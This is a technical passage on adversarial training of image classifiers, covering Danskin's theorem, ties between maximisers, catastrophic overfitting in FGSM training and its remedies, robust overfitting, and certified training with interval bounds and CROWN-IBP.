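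*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of Danskin's theorem that also covers networks with ReLUs. A valid generalised gradient still requires at least one true maximiser. In the paper's example, the gradient at a point that is not a maximiser is zero, so training stops although the worst-case loss could still fall.

### When several worst points tie

A training step can raise the worst-case loss even if the attack finds an exact maximizer. Suppose two points in the perturbation set tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). If the attack returns the first point, the corollary gives a step along −(1, 2). Per unit of step size, the first loss falls by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the second rises by 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and so does the worst-case loss. A step along −(1, 0) would have lowered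 both losses by 1.

Danskin's theorem gives the right answer here because it takes the largest rate over all maximisers. Along −(1, 2) the rates are −5 and 3, so the worst-case loss changes at a rate of 3. The mistake is in the proof of the corollary, where Mądry and colleagues show that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and conclude that it must fall in the opposite direction. That is true of a differentiable function, but a tie between maximisers can produce a kink from which the loss rises both ways, as it does here, at a rate of 5 along (1, 2) and 3 along −(1, 2).

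*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary in which the worst-case loss rises whatever the learning rate. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a simpler one in a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues. The loss is θδ, where θ is a single weight and the adversary chooses δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so according to the corollary, lowering θ should reduce the worst-case loss. But |θ| is already at its minimum, and any step away from θ = 0 raises it.

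The corrected method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several adversarial examples for each input. Raina and colleagues describe it as combining the examples' gradients with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The steepest descent direction is the negative of the shortest vector such a combination can produce. For the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), equal weights give the shortest vector, (1, 0). If the shortest vector is zero, as in Cevher's example, no direction lowers all the tied losses, so the model's parameters should stay where they are.

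### Do ties matter in practice?

Minimising a maximum tends to produce exact ties, because training lowers the highest loss until another point's loss is equally high, after which the maximum can switch between the two. Ties therefore can't be ignored on the grounds that they are rare at randomly chosen weights, which is the reason for ignoring the kinks of ReLUs.

The same problem occurs when the losses are nearly tied and the step is too large. If the first loss in the example exceeds the second by a gap g, the step along −(1, 2) lowers the worst-case loss only if its size is below g/3, because a larger step raises the second loss above the old maximum.

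Near-ties seem to be common, since the PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues described earlier ended at separate points with similar losses. These points were about as far apart as random points of the perturbation set, and the directions to them from the original image were almost at right angles. The loss dipped along the line between two such points but stayed well above that of a random point. Mądry and colleagues took the similar losses as evidence that PGD solves the inner maximisation well. In the talk on Robey and colleagues, Cevher uses a similar experiment to argue that maximisers are typically not unique, which is where the corollary of Mądry and colleagues fails. Finding separate points with similar losses therefore makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely.

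But a single bad step need not ruin training. After a step of size t along −(1, 2), the second loss is higher, so a perfect search returns the second point. The next step, along −(1, −2), raises the first loss by 3t and lowers the second by 5t. Over the two steps, both losses fall by 2t, as much as they would after two steps along −(1, 0). Ties make the path zigzag, but repeated searches correct the direction. The two failures are more serious in combination, because if the search returns the first point every time, the second loss rises by 3t at every step.

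Theory supports this picture when the loss is a convex function of the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. Small enough steps against a subgradient bring the weights closer to a minimum, even when the loss temporarily rises. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the argument applies to them only by analogy.

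Experiments also suggest that ties are not the main obstacle. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training early on, and was more stable, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (rescaling each neuron's values using their mean and spread over the current batch). But ordinary PGD training still did better on the much more typical networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation. They report that current theory cannot explain this. As described earlier, nearly all the apparent advantage of a version of DDi for text classifiers came from overconfidence that weakened the attacks.

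### Different objectives for the attacker and the trainer

A perfect search can also return an unhelpful point if it maximises the wrong loss. Robey and colleagues observe that cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. The trainer can limit errors by lowering this bound, but the attacker can raise it without causing an error. They conclude that the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the classification error while the trainer minimises an upper bound. The two players then have different objectives, so the game between them is no longer zero-sum.

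One of their examples needs only a linear classifier with three classes and two input coordinates. The scores are (−x2, −x1, x1), the input is (0, −1), and the first class is correct. The adversary may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The move that maximizes cross-entropy ends at (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still correct. A diagonal move of the same length gives scores of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and causes a misclassification, even though its cross-entropy is 0.92, compared with 0.97 for the first move.

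BETA-AT uses the Best Targeted Attack described earlier to maximise the margin loss, then minimises cross-entropy at the point with the highest margin loss found. The maximum margin loss is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists, so it serves the same purpose as a lower bound on the 0-1 loss, although it is not one because it can exceed 1.

Robey and colleagues claim that using cross-entropy for both players voids all guarantees on robustness. This goes too far if the inner maximisation is exact. Every misclassified point has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, so

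log 2 × adversarial error ≤ average cross-entropy at the points with the largest margin loss ≤ average of the highest cross-entropy.

The middle quantity is what BETA-AT would minimise with a perfect search, and the right-hand one is the usual objective of adversarial training. Both are upper bounds on the adversarial error, and BETA-AT's is tighter. In the three-class example, ordinary adversarial training would first lower the loss at the harmless point, but once that loss fell below 0.92, the misclassified point could become the maximiser. Searching with cross-entropy instead of the margin loss therefore wastes training effort, but the upper bound still holds. With an inexact search, neither bound is guaranteed. On the two-class example network, cross-entropy and the margin loss rank all points identically, so BETA-AT started from x = 0 would also train at x = 1.

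Robey and colleagues trained a standard 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and selected the best checkpoint on held-out validation data. In the table, TRADES and MART are widely used variants of adversarial training, and the number after each method is the number of attack steps per search. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of their five test attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy, final | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, final |
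|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.21% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.42% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 | 77.20% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.30% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 81.72% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, BETA-AT is about as robust as the alternatives, but it stays robust if training continues. The other methods lose between two and four points to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the use of cross-entropy in the attack.

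Their experiment does not isolate that cause. BETA-AT runs a separate search for every wrong class, so on CIFAR-10 it computes about nine times as many attack gradients as PGD with the same number of steps. A fair test would give PGD the same computation, for example through nine restarts per image, but the table has no such row. As a test-time attack, their method with 30 steps left robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's on nine leading models, and took about a fifth of the time. But targeted APGD, an existing attack, gave equal or slightly lower robust accuracy on all nine with the same number of steps, so the new attack was no stronger.

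Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, tested a similar idea with less extra computation. With two classes and margin z, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−z)). Their attacker instead maximises −log(1 + e^z), a lower bound on the 0-1 loss. With more classes, it targets only the highest-scoring wrong class. On CIFAR-10 with 16 attack steps at ε = 8/255, training with this loss gave a robust accuracy of 48.79%, against 48.92% for ordinary PGD training. Together, the two papers suggest that searching each class separately may matter more than changing the loss. The comparison is loose, though, because Mianjy and Arora trained for only 20 passes over the data, which may be too few for robust overfitting to appear.

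Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed version of their method that trains on the points found for all the wrong classes and gives more weight to those with larger margin losses. This resembles DDi, since equal weights would give the step along −(1, 0) in the earlier example of a tie. However, the margin losses set the weights, so the combined step is not always the steepest.

### How strong the training attack must be

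Mianjy and Arora also varied the number of PGD steps used in training. They tested every network at ε = 8/255 with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. The results below are for networks trained at the same ε.

| Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.48% | 20.06% |
| 4 | 87.75% | 34.21% |
| 16 | 78.40% | 48.92% |
| 32 | 77.93% | 48.94% |

A weak training attack leaves the network accurate but fragile. At ε = 8/255, raising the number of attack steps from 2 to 16 more than doubles the robust accuracy, while going from 16 to 32 adds almost nothing. At ε = 2/255, four steps do about as well as 32, so a smaller perturbation set needs a less thorough search. Some of the difference at 8/255 may arise because short runs do not reach the edge of the set.

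The levelling-off agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that PGD's loss rises quickly and then stays flat. It supports their practical claim that PGD is good enough for training, even though their corollary is false, but it cannot rule out maxima that neither the training attack nor the test attack reaches.

A second experiment suggests that the training attack can be much weaker than the test attack. Mianjy and Arora trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and attacked them with changes of Euclidean length up to 2. On an ordinary network, PGD with cross-entropy found errors on 0.3% of test images, while PGD with their reflected loss found errors on 25.6%. With two classes, both losses have the same maximisers, so the difference must come from how well PGD searches for them. This is probably because the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes on confident predictions,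 while the reflected loss remains steep.

Training with the weak attack nevertheless lowered the error under the strong one from 25.6% to 3.4%. Training with the strong attack lowered it to 0.8%. Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. These results support that conclusion, but training with the weak attack left about four times as many errors as training with the strong one. The network trained with the weak attack had an error of only 0.2% under that same attack, which therefore failed to find most of the errors that the strong attack found.

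### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A convergence theorem for adversarial training has to cover both the search for an attack and the weight updates. Mianjy and Arora point out that earlier theorems for neural networks assumed that an optimal attack was available. They prove a result that covers both for a network with one hidden layer, two classes, Euclidean perturbations and leaky ReLUs. A leaky ReLU returns its input if that is positive and α times its input otherwise, with α between 0 and 1.

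The result assumes that a straight boundary separates the two classes with a gap γ on each side, that the attack radius ν is smaller than γ, and that the attack uses the reflected loss. It holds for any network width and any bounded starting weights. Reaching error e takes a number of updates proportional to 1/((γ − ν)²e²), and each update needs more attack steps as e shrinks.

The guarantee counts only errors that exceed a threshold β. An input counts if some allowed change pushes the margin below −β, after the first-layer weights have been scaled to have total size 1. The proof requires

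β ≥ 2ν(1 − α)κ√m,

where m is the number of hidden neurons and κ is the size of each output weight. This condition is very restrictive. A bound in their own proof implies that the rescaled network has a Lipschitz constant of at most κ√m, so a change of length ν can lower its margin by at most νκ√m. If α is below 0.5, the threshold is larger than that. No correctly classified input can then cross it, and the theorem covers only inputs that the network already misclassifies without an attack. Common choices of α, such as 0.01, are far below 0.5.

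Another corollary allows any positive β, however small, by shrinking the output weights. But this shrinks every margin by the same factor, so for a given first layer the theorem still covers the same errors. When α = 1, the threshold is zero and the guarantee applies to the full adversarial error, but the network is then linear. Mianjy and Arora explain that small margins are difficult because, if the best attack barely changes the prediction, the time PGD needs to find it can grow without limit.

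*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training may never converge, even with exact attacks. The paper studies a linear classifier with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on large weights. In each round, the adversary finds the worst change to the data for the current weights, and the trainer then fully refits the weights to the changed data.

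A feature might average 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with ε = 0.25. If its weight is positive, the adversary moves the first average to −0.15 and the second to 0.15. This reverses the feature's relationship to the classes, so the next fit gives it a zero or negative weight. If the weight is negative, the adversary moves the averages to 0.35 and −0.35, and the next fit gives it a zero or positive weight. Balcan and colleagues call such a feature non-robust because its average is no larger than ε. They prove that with one reliable feature, enough non-robust ones and a strong enough penalty, the classifier keeps putting substantial weight on non-robust features and the weights never converge.

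The game does have a stable solution, in which the adversary moves both averages to exactly zero and the trainer gives the feature no weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve alone, has the same weights, with zero weight on all non-robust features. Minimising the exact worst-case loss directly also gives a robust classifier, so the objective is sound. Training fails because it fits the weights completely to an attack that was the worst only for the old weights.

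Danskin's theorem covers only small changes in the weights, so it does not justify such large moves. Practical adversarial training takes one small step and then attacks again. If every input contributes to the hinge loss, the average gradient in the example has size at most 0.35, ignoring the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.01, a typical step would move the weight past zero by at most 0.0035, and the next attack would push it back. The weight would hover near its robust value instead of swinging widely. The theorem is therefore more a warning about training too long on stale adversarial examples than a prediction about the usual loop.

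### What a low training loss implies

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. This holds for the robust risk, which uses the true maximum loss for each input. But the loss measured in training is taken at the points PGD found, so it may be lower than that maximum.

Suppose the average cross-entropy at these points is 0.2. Each input that the attack causes the network to misclassify contributes at least log 2, or 0.69, so the attack error on the training data is at most 0.2/0.69 = 29%. If 0.2 were the average of the true maxima, the adversarial error would also be at most 29%. The attack loss doesn't guarantee this, because the true maximum loss may be much higher on inputs where the search failed. After nine training steps, the example network has an attack loss of 0.20 but an adversarial error of 100% on its single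 input.

Training can lower the attack's loss either by making the network more robust or by increasing obscurity, Uesato and colleagues' term for the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss the attack achieves. In the example, obscurity rises from 0.50 to 0.77 while the true worst-case loss does not change. Training against a one-step attack is the extreme case.

The measured gaps are much smaller with multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 50.0% on test images under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% with 20 steps. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 93.2% under a single run of the 40-step training attack and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The training attacks therefore missed errors on at least 4.2% of the CIFAR-10 images and 3.9% of the MNIST images, although both networks are much more robust than ordinarily trained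 ones.

A low training loss also applies only to the training inputs. Robustness on new inputs can fall as training continues, an effect called robust overfitting. Checking robustness on held-out data addresses this problem, but the attack used in the check can still miss errors, as it can on the training inputs.

A high training loss, by contrast, is a valid lower bound on the true worst-case loss for the training inputs. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD at ε = 0.3, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. The attack misses no errors on such a network, because with ten equally common classes its error is 90% with or without an attack.

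## When training against a one-step attack hides errors from it

A low training loss is least informative when the training attack takes only one step. One-step attacks are appealing because they are fast. Each weight update with FGSM takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training, compared with about eight times for seven-step PGD. FGSM training often goes well for many epochs (passes over the training data) and then fails abruptly. Accuracy against PGD drops to about zero, while accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) called this catastrophic overfitting.

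### The collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
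| FGSM from a random start, step ε | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Clean accuracy gives no warning, since the two collapsed networks have some of the highest values in the table.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) followed a similar network through the collapse, which came at around epoch 23 of 30. PGD accuracy on test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. FGSM therefore searched for errors nearly as well as PGD for most of the run, but after the collapse it missed errors on at least 86.7% of the images.

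The change is faster than these epoch-by-epoch figures suggest. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the network every 25 batches and found that the drop took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. In another set of measurements, taken 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

### How the single step loses the worst point

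FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear, but training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only at those examples. A network can therefore meet the training objective by making the loss nonlinear between the original image and the FGSM example.

Take a single input and let t be the distance moved in FGSM's direction, as a fraction of ε. Compare two networks with these margins:

straight: m(t) = 1 − 0.8t

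bent: m(t) = 1 − 6t + 6t²

Both margins fall as t increases from 0, so FGSM jumps to t = 1 in both cases. There, the straight network has a margin of 0.2 and a logistic loss of 0.60, which is its worst case in this direction. The bent network has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31 at the same point, so the training objective favours it. But its margin is negative between t = 0.21 and t = 0.79, with a minimum of −0.5 and a loss of 0.97 at t = 0.5. PGD with steps of a quarter of ε finds an error on its first step.

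Once the loss surface has bent, FGSM's step passes over the misclassified points and lands where the loss is low, so training on the points it reaches no longer straightens the surface. Danskin's theorem does not justify the weight update either, because FGSM's point no longer maximises the loss.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this kind of bend in a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255. Its FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists the step sizes used in training but not some smaller ones.

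Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse at ε = 10/255 even in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel-level noise, so a small change to the image switched many ReLUs on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero made the network nearly linear again around each image. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

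Researchers disagree about whether the weights reach this state because it lowers the loss or merely drift there. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a still-robust running average of earlier weights. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights removed 69% to 77% of the PGD accuracy, but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% and ended no lower. Pan concludes that the weights drift because the loss barely pushes them back.

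This evidence is weaker than it looks. Averaged weights often have a lower loss than the weights being averaged, so the collapse may still have lowered the loss compared with the network just before it. The training also used label smoothing, which discourages full confidence and keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for a perfect network. Guessing gives a loss of 2.3, so a 7.5% change could be about a sixth of the range between a perfect network and guessing. In the four-filter network, the FGSM loss did fall during the collapse. On either account, training on this loss does not reverse the collapse.

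Another explanation is that the network can infer the correct label from FGSM's noise, because FGSM uses that label to compute the noise. This would explain why accuracy on FGSM images sometimes exceeds clean accuracy. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern planted in its inputs.

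### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the loss is to linear with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

expected value of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ),

where η is a random point in the max-norm ball of radius ε, and the expectation is over inputs and η. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A loss that is linear within the ball has an alignment of 1. For the one-dimensional networks above, with t between −1 and 1, the alignment is 1 for the straight margin and 0.5 for the bent one.

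Alignment is high in a newly initialised network, starting at 0.85 in the 18-layer network, which helps explain why FGSM training works at first. During the collapse, that network's alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the original image gave almost no information about the gradient at other points in the set.

High alignment shows that FGSM is a good attack on the network, not that the network is robust. Linear classifiers have perfect alignment, yet the one Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had an adversarial error of 99%.

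Measuring gradient alignment takes extra gradient computations. Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, which uses almost only what training already computes. It compares the gradient at the attack's starting point with the gradient at the adversarial example. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan compared the direction of the training attack with that of PGD, and found that the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Both warnings come less than an epoch ahead, so a check at the end of each epoch can miss them.

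### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work by making the training examples more varied. FGSM started from the original image changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network isn't trained on smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD training example to a corner of the perturbation set, where each pixel changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so interior examples are not necessary. They argue that a random start helps because cutting the result back to the perturbation set makes the average change smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. A random start with a step of 10/255 produces changes about as long, in Euclidean distance, as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. With early stopping, these two methods reached 45.60%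 and 45.35%, while plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%.

But the size of the changes cannot be the whole explanation. N-FGSM, a later method, draws its starting noise from a range wider than ε and does not cut the result back, so its changes can be larger than ε, yet it is more reliable than an ordinary random start. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also report in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* that adding noise to the images is enough to prevent the collapse.

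### Remedies compared

The most controlled comparison is in *FastAT Benchmark*, where Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same 18-layer network with each method for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For every run they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so all the rows below include early stopping. They also averaged the weights over time. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each accuracy over three runs.

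| Training method | Added remedy | Time | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 33 minutes | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| FGSM-RS | random start | 32 minutes | 43.09 ± 5.33% |
| N-FGSM | larger noise | 32 minutes | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| GradAlign | penalty on low gradient alignment | 94 minutes | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
| ELLE | penalty on non-linearity | 49 minutes | 32.46 ± 25.27% |
| LIET | removal of label information | 43 minutes | 49.99 ± 0.15% |
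| PGD | more attack steps | 117 minutes | 50.49 ± 0.15% |

Early stopping alone takes no extra training time but recovers only the robustness the network had reached before the collapse. It also lowers clean accuracy, which was 69% for plain FGSM and 79% for N-FGSM.

N-FGSM has the best trade-off here, with almost the same robustness as GradAlign in about a third of the training time. GradAlign is slow because it adds one minus the gradient alignment to the loss, so each update has to differentiate through a gradient. The strength of this penalty also needs careful tuning. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, found that the published setting still led to a collapse on a larger network, and had to make the penalty five times as strong. Their own method applies single-step perturbations to hidden layers as well as the input and takes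 about as long as FGSM.

LIET comes within half a percentage point of PGD in under half the time. This fits the idea that label information in the attack contributes to the collapse but does not prove it.

ELLE's large spread suggests that one run collapsed. If two of its three runs gave equal results, the mean and standard deviation imply accuracies of about 47% for those two and 3% for the third. The same calculation for 50-step PGD gives about 37% for the third run. PGD therefore probably missed errors on about a third of the test images in that run, and choosing the checkpoint by PGD accuracy did not prevent this.

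A method that works on CIFAR-10 can fail on other datasets. On PathMNIST, a dataset of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM had 74.86% accuracy on clean images but only 1.90% under AutoAttack. They searched for better settings for the existing methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, reached 35.54% on PathMNIST. It uses gradients from earlier batches to estimate how sharply the loss surface bends, and shortens the attack step when the bend is sharp. It also draws a random step size for each pixel. On CIFAR-10, it used the longest allowed step almost throughout, but on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step. Teymourian and colleagues emphasise variety in the perturbations, but adapting the step size mattered far more on PathMNIST. Removing the adaptive step size lowered PGD accuracy from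 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step sizes lowered it only to 45.35%.

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight percentage points below its best value. The underlying training method also penalises differences between the scores on clean and attacked images. In four CIFAR-10 runs, it reached an average AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45% without a collapse, in about half the time of PGD training. The results are sensitive to the timing of the reset. In one run, a threshold of eight points gave a final accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of ten gave 7.94%. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too.

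The evidence for the reset is still limited, because it triggered in only one of the four runs. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

### Can multi-step training collapse too?

Two attack steps are sometimes too few. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared several methods on CIFAR-10 without early stopping and averaged the results over five runs. "Free" training reuses each batch eight times, each time computing the gradients for both the attack and the weight update in a single backward pass.

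| Training | PGD accuracy, ε = 8/255 | PGD accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Free training | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, two steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, two steps, with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At ε = 16/255, two-step PGD's results had a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. Each PGD step is as long as an FGSM step at ε = 8/255, the size at which plain FGSM training fails. Adding GradAlign prevented the collapse. Two-step PGD also became unreliable at ε = 12/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

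Ten-step training did not collapse in any of these tests. More steps make a collapse less likely because each step relies on the gradient over a shorter distance, but no theorem gives a number of steps that always prevents it.

Training against a one-step attack can also make a network robust. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with randomly started FGSM and with PGD, then checked both with the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues at ε = 0.1. The true robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Verification at ε = 0.3, the value used in training, took too long to complete.

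### Robust overfitting is a different failure

Robust overfitting, the gradual decline in test robustness described earlier, occurs even when the training attack is strong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Under that attack, its error on test images fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while its error on training images kept falling. The attack still works, but the network's robustness on training images carries over less well to new ones.

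Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained another network using randomly started FGSM with a step of 7/255, small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting. Its error under PGD on test images still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise found that test robustness declined slightly when they trained for longer with GradAlign.

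The two failures may still share a cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that in both cases networks lose features shared by several classes, and that in a catastrophic collapse they lose almost all of them. But the failures could cause this loss rather than result from it.

To tell them apart, measure accuracy on both training and held-out images, using the training attack and a much stronger one.

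| Images and attack | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, training attack | high | high and often rising |
| Training images, stronger attack | near zero | high |
| Held-out images, training attack | high | falling |
| Held-out images, stronger attack | near zero | falling |

Error on the training images under the stronger attack distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, error is much higher under the stronger attack than under the training attack, even on images the network trained on. Robust overfitting instead produces much higher error on test images than on training images, even under the training attack. A better training attack addresses catastrophic overfitting, while an earlier checkpoint helps with robust overfitting.

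Wong and colleagues detected the collapse with a very small version of this test, running five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch. But PGD with too few steps can miss the collapse. Pan found that a collapsed network had 86% accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255, while ten-step PGD found errors on most images. Another of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high accuracy on held-out images even under ten-step PGD, so it is worth running AutoAttack on the chosen checkpoint, including on some of the training images.

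## Training on the upper bound or between the two bounds

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, but that loss may be far below the worst-case loss. Certified training instead lowers a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss. Verifiers can certify far more inputs on the resulting networks, but these networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Most recent methods limit these extra mistakes by training on a loss between the attack's loss and the proved bound.

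### From margins to a bound on the loss

Cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between the correct class's score and the other scores, and it falls whenever one of these gaps grows. Suppose a verifier has proved that s_y − s_j is at least m_j throughout the perturbation set, for every wrong class j. Then

worst-case cross-entropy ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), summed over every wrong class j.

Gradient descent can minimise the right-hand side like any other loss. With more than two classes, this bound can exceed the true worst case even if every m_j is exact, because the gaps may reach their minima at different inputs.

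On the example network with ε = 0.7, the worst margin is 0.55, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.46. PGD from x = 0 stops at x = 0.7, where the loss is 0.42. IBP's margin bound of −0.15 gives an upper bound of 0.77 on the loss.

If the verifier cannot certify an input, at least one m_j is zero or negative, so the upper bound on the loss is at least log 2. A low average upper bound therefore limits the adversarial error on the training inputs, whereas a low attack loss does not.

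Raghunathan and colleagues argue that an upper bound is also safer to minimise. Minimising a lower bound can lead to weights where the bound is loose, because the objective is misleadingly low there. An upper bound is misleadingly high where it is loose, so minimising it tends to lead away from such weights.

In the example network with ε = 1, PGD training from x = 0 changed only the output weight v1 for nine steps and did not correct the error at x = −1. The IBP lower bound on the margin is 1.5 + 2v1 + 0.5v2 while both weights are negative, because h1 can be as high as 2 and h2 as high as 0.5. This bound starts at −1.5, and the first step of training on it raises both weights. With the same learning rate, the bound becomes positive after about 35 steps, which proves the input robust.

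In the same run, the loose bound makes the network lose a harmless feature. Training raises v1 from −0.5 to about 0.08, although v1 has no effect on the margin at the true worst point. The cause is again that IBP combines maxima of h1 and h2 that occur at different inputs. Researchers call this loss of harmless features over-regularisation, and in a deep network it can affect most of the neurons.

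### Training with intervals

Intervals widen quickly in a deep network. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply an interval's radius by 10 to 100. ReLUs shrink the intervals, but not enough to offset this growth unless the training objective includes the bound. IBP training keeps the bound small by making nearly all neurons stable and most of them inactive. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, interval bounds left 65.5% of the neurons unstable in a network trained with PGD, but only 1.2% in one trained with IBP. On unaltered images, 36.5% of the neurons were active in the PGD-trained network and 26.2% in the IBP-trained one.

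Gowal and colleagues made IBP training work by introducing the bound gradually. Their loss is

κ × (cross-entropy on the unaltered input) + (1 − κ) × (IBP bound on the worst-case cross-entropy).

Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and raises ε to its final value. At ε = 0 the two losses are equal, so the network first learns to classify and then adapts to slowly widening intervals. Tests without the ε schedule confirmed that it was necessary. The final ε is often larger than the one used for testing, which improves robustness on new images.

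IBP is fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD. A sped-up version of Wong and Kolter's dual bound took two minutes.

### CROWN-IBP

IBP training can still fail early on, when the intervals are very loose. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines IBP with CROWN's backward linear bounds. Ordinary CROWN runs backward passes for the hidden neurons, which take too long to repeat at every training step, so CROWN-IBP takes the neurons' ranges from IBP and runs the backward pass only for the final margins. For ten classes, this takes roughly ten times as much computation as a forward pass, regardless of the number of hidden neurons.

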